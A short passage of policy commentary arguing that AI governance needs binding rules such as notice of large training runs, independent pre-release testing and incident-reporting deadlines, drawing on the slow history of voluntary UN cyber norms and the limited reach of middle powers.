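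Voluntary rules can also go years without becoming binding. Government experts first met at the UN to discuss cyberspace in 2004 and agreed on 11 norms of responsible behaviour in 2015, according to an article in The Indian Express. Those norms are still voluntary, and attacks on essential services continue. The article calls for a small set of binding rules for AI from the start, including advance notice of large training runs, independent testing before release and a fixed deadline for reporting incidents.

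Middle powers could write those rules now, test them on developers that want to sell in their markets, and train the inspectors whom a wider agreement would need. But they could not inspect or stop an American or Chinese programme that sold nothing to them. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports British leadership of the G20 effort but adds that Britain needs the United States and China to join.
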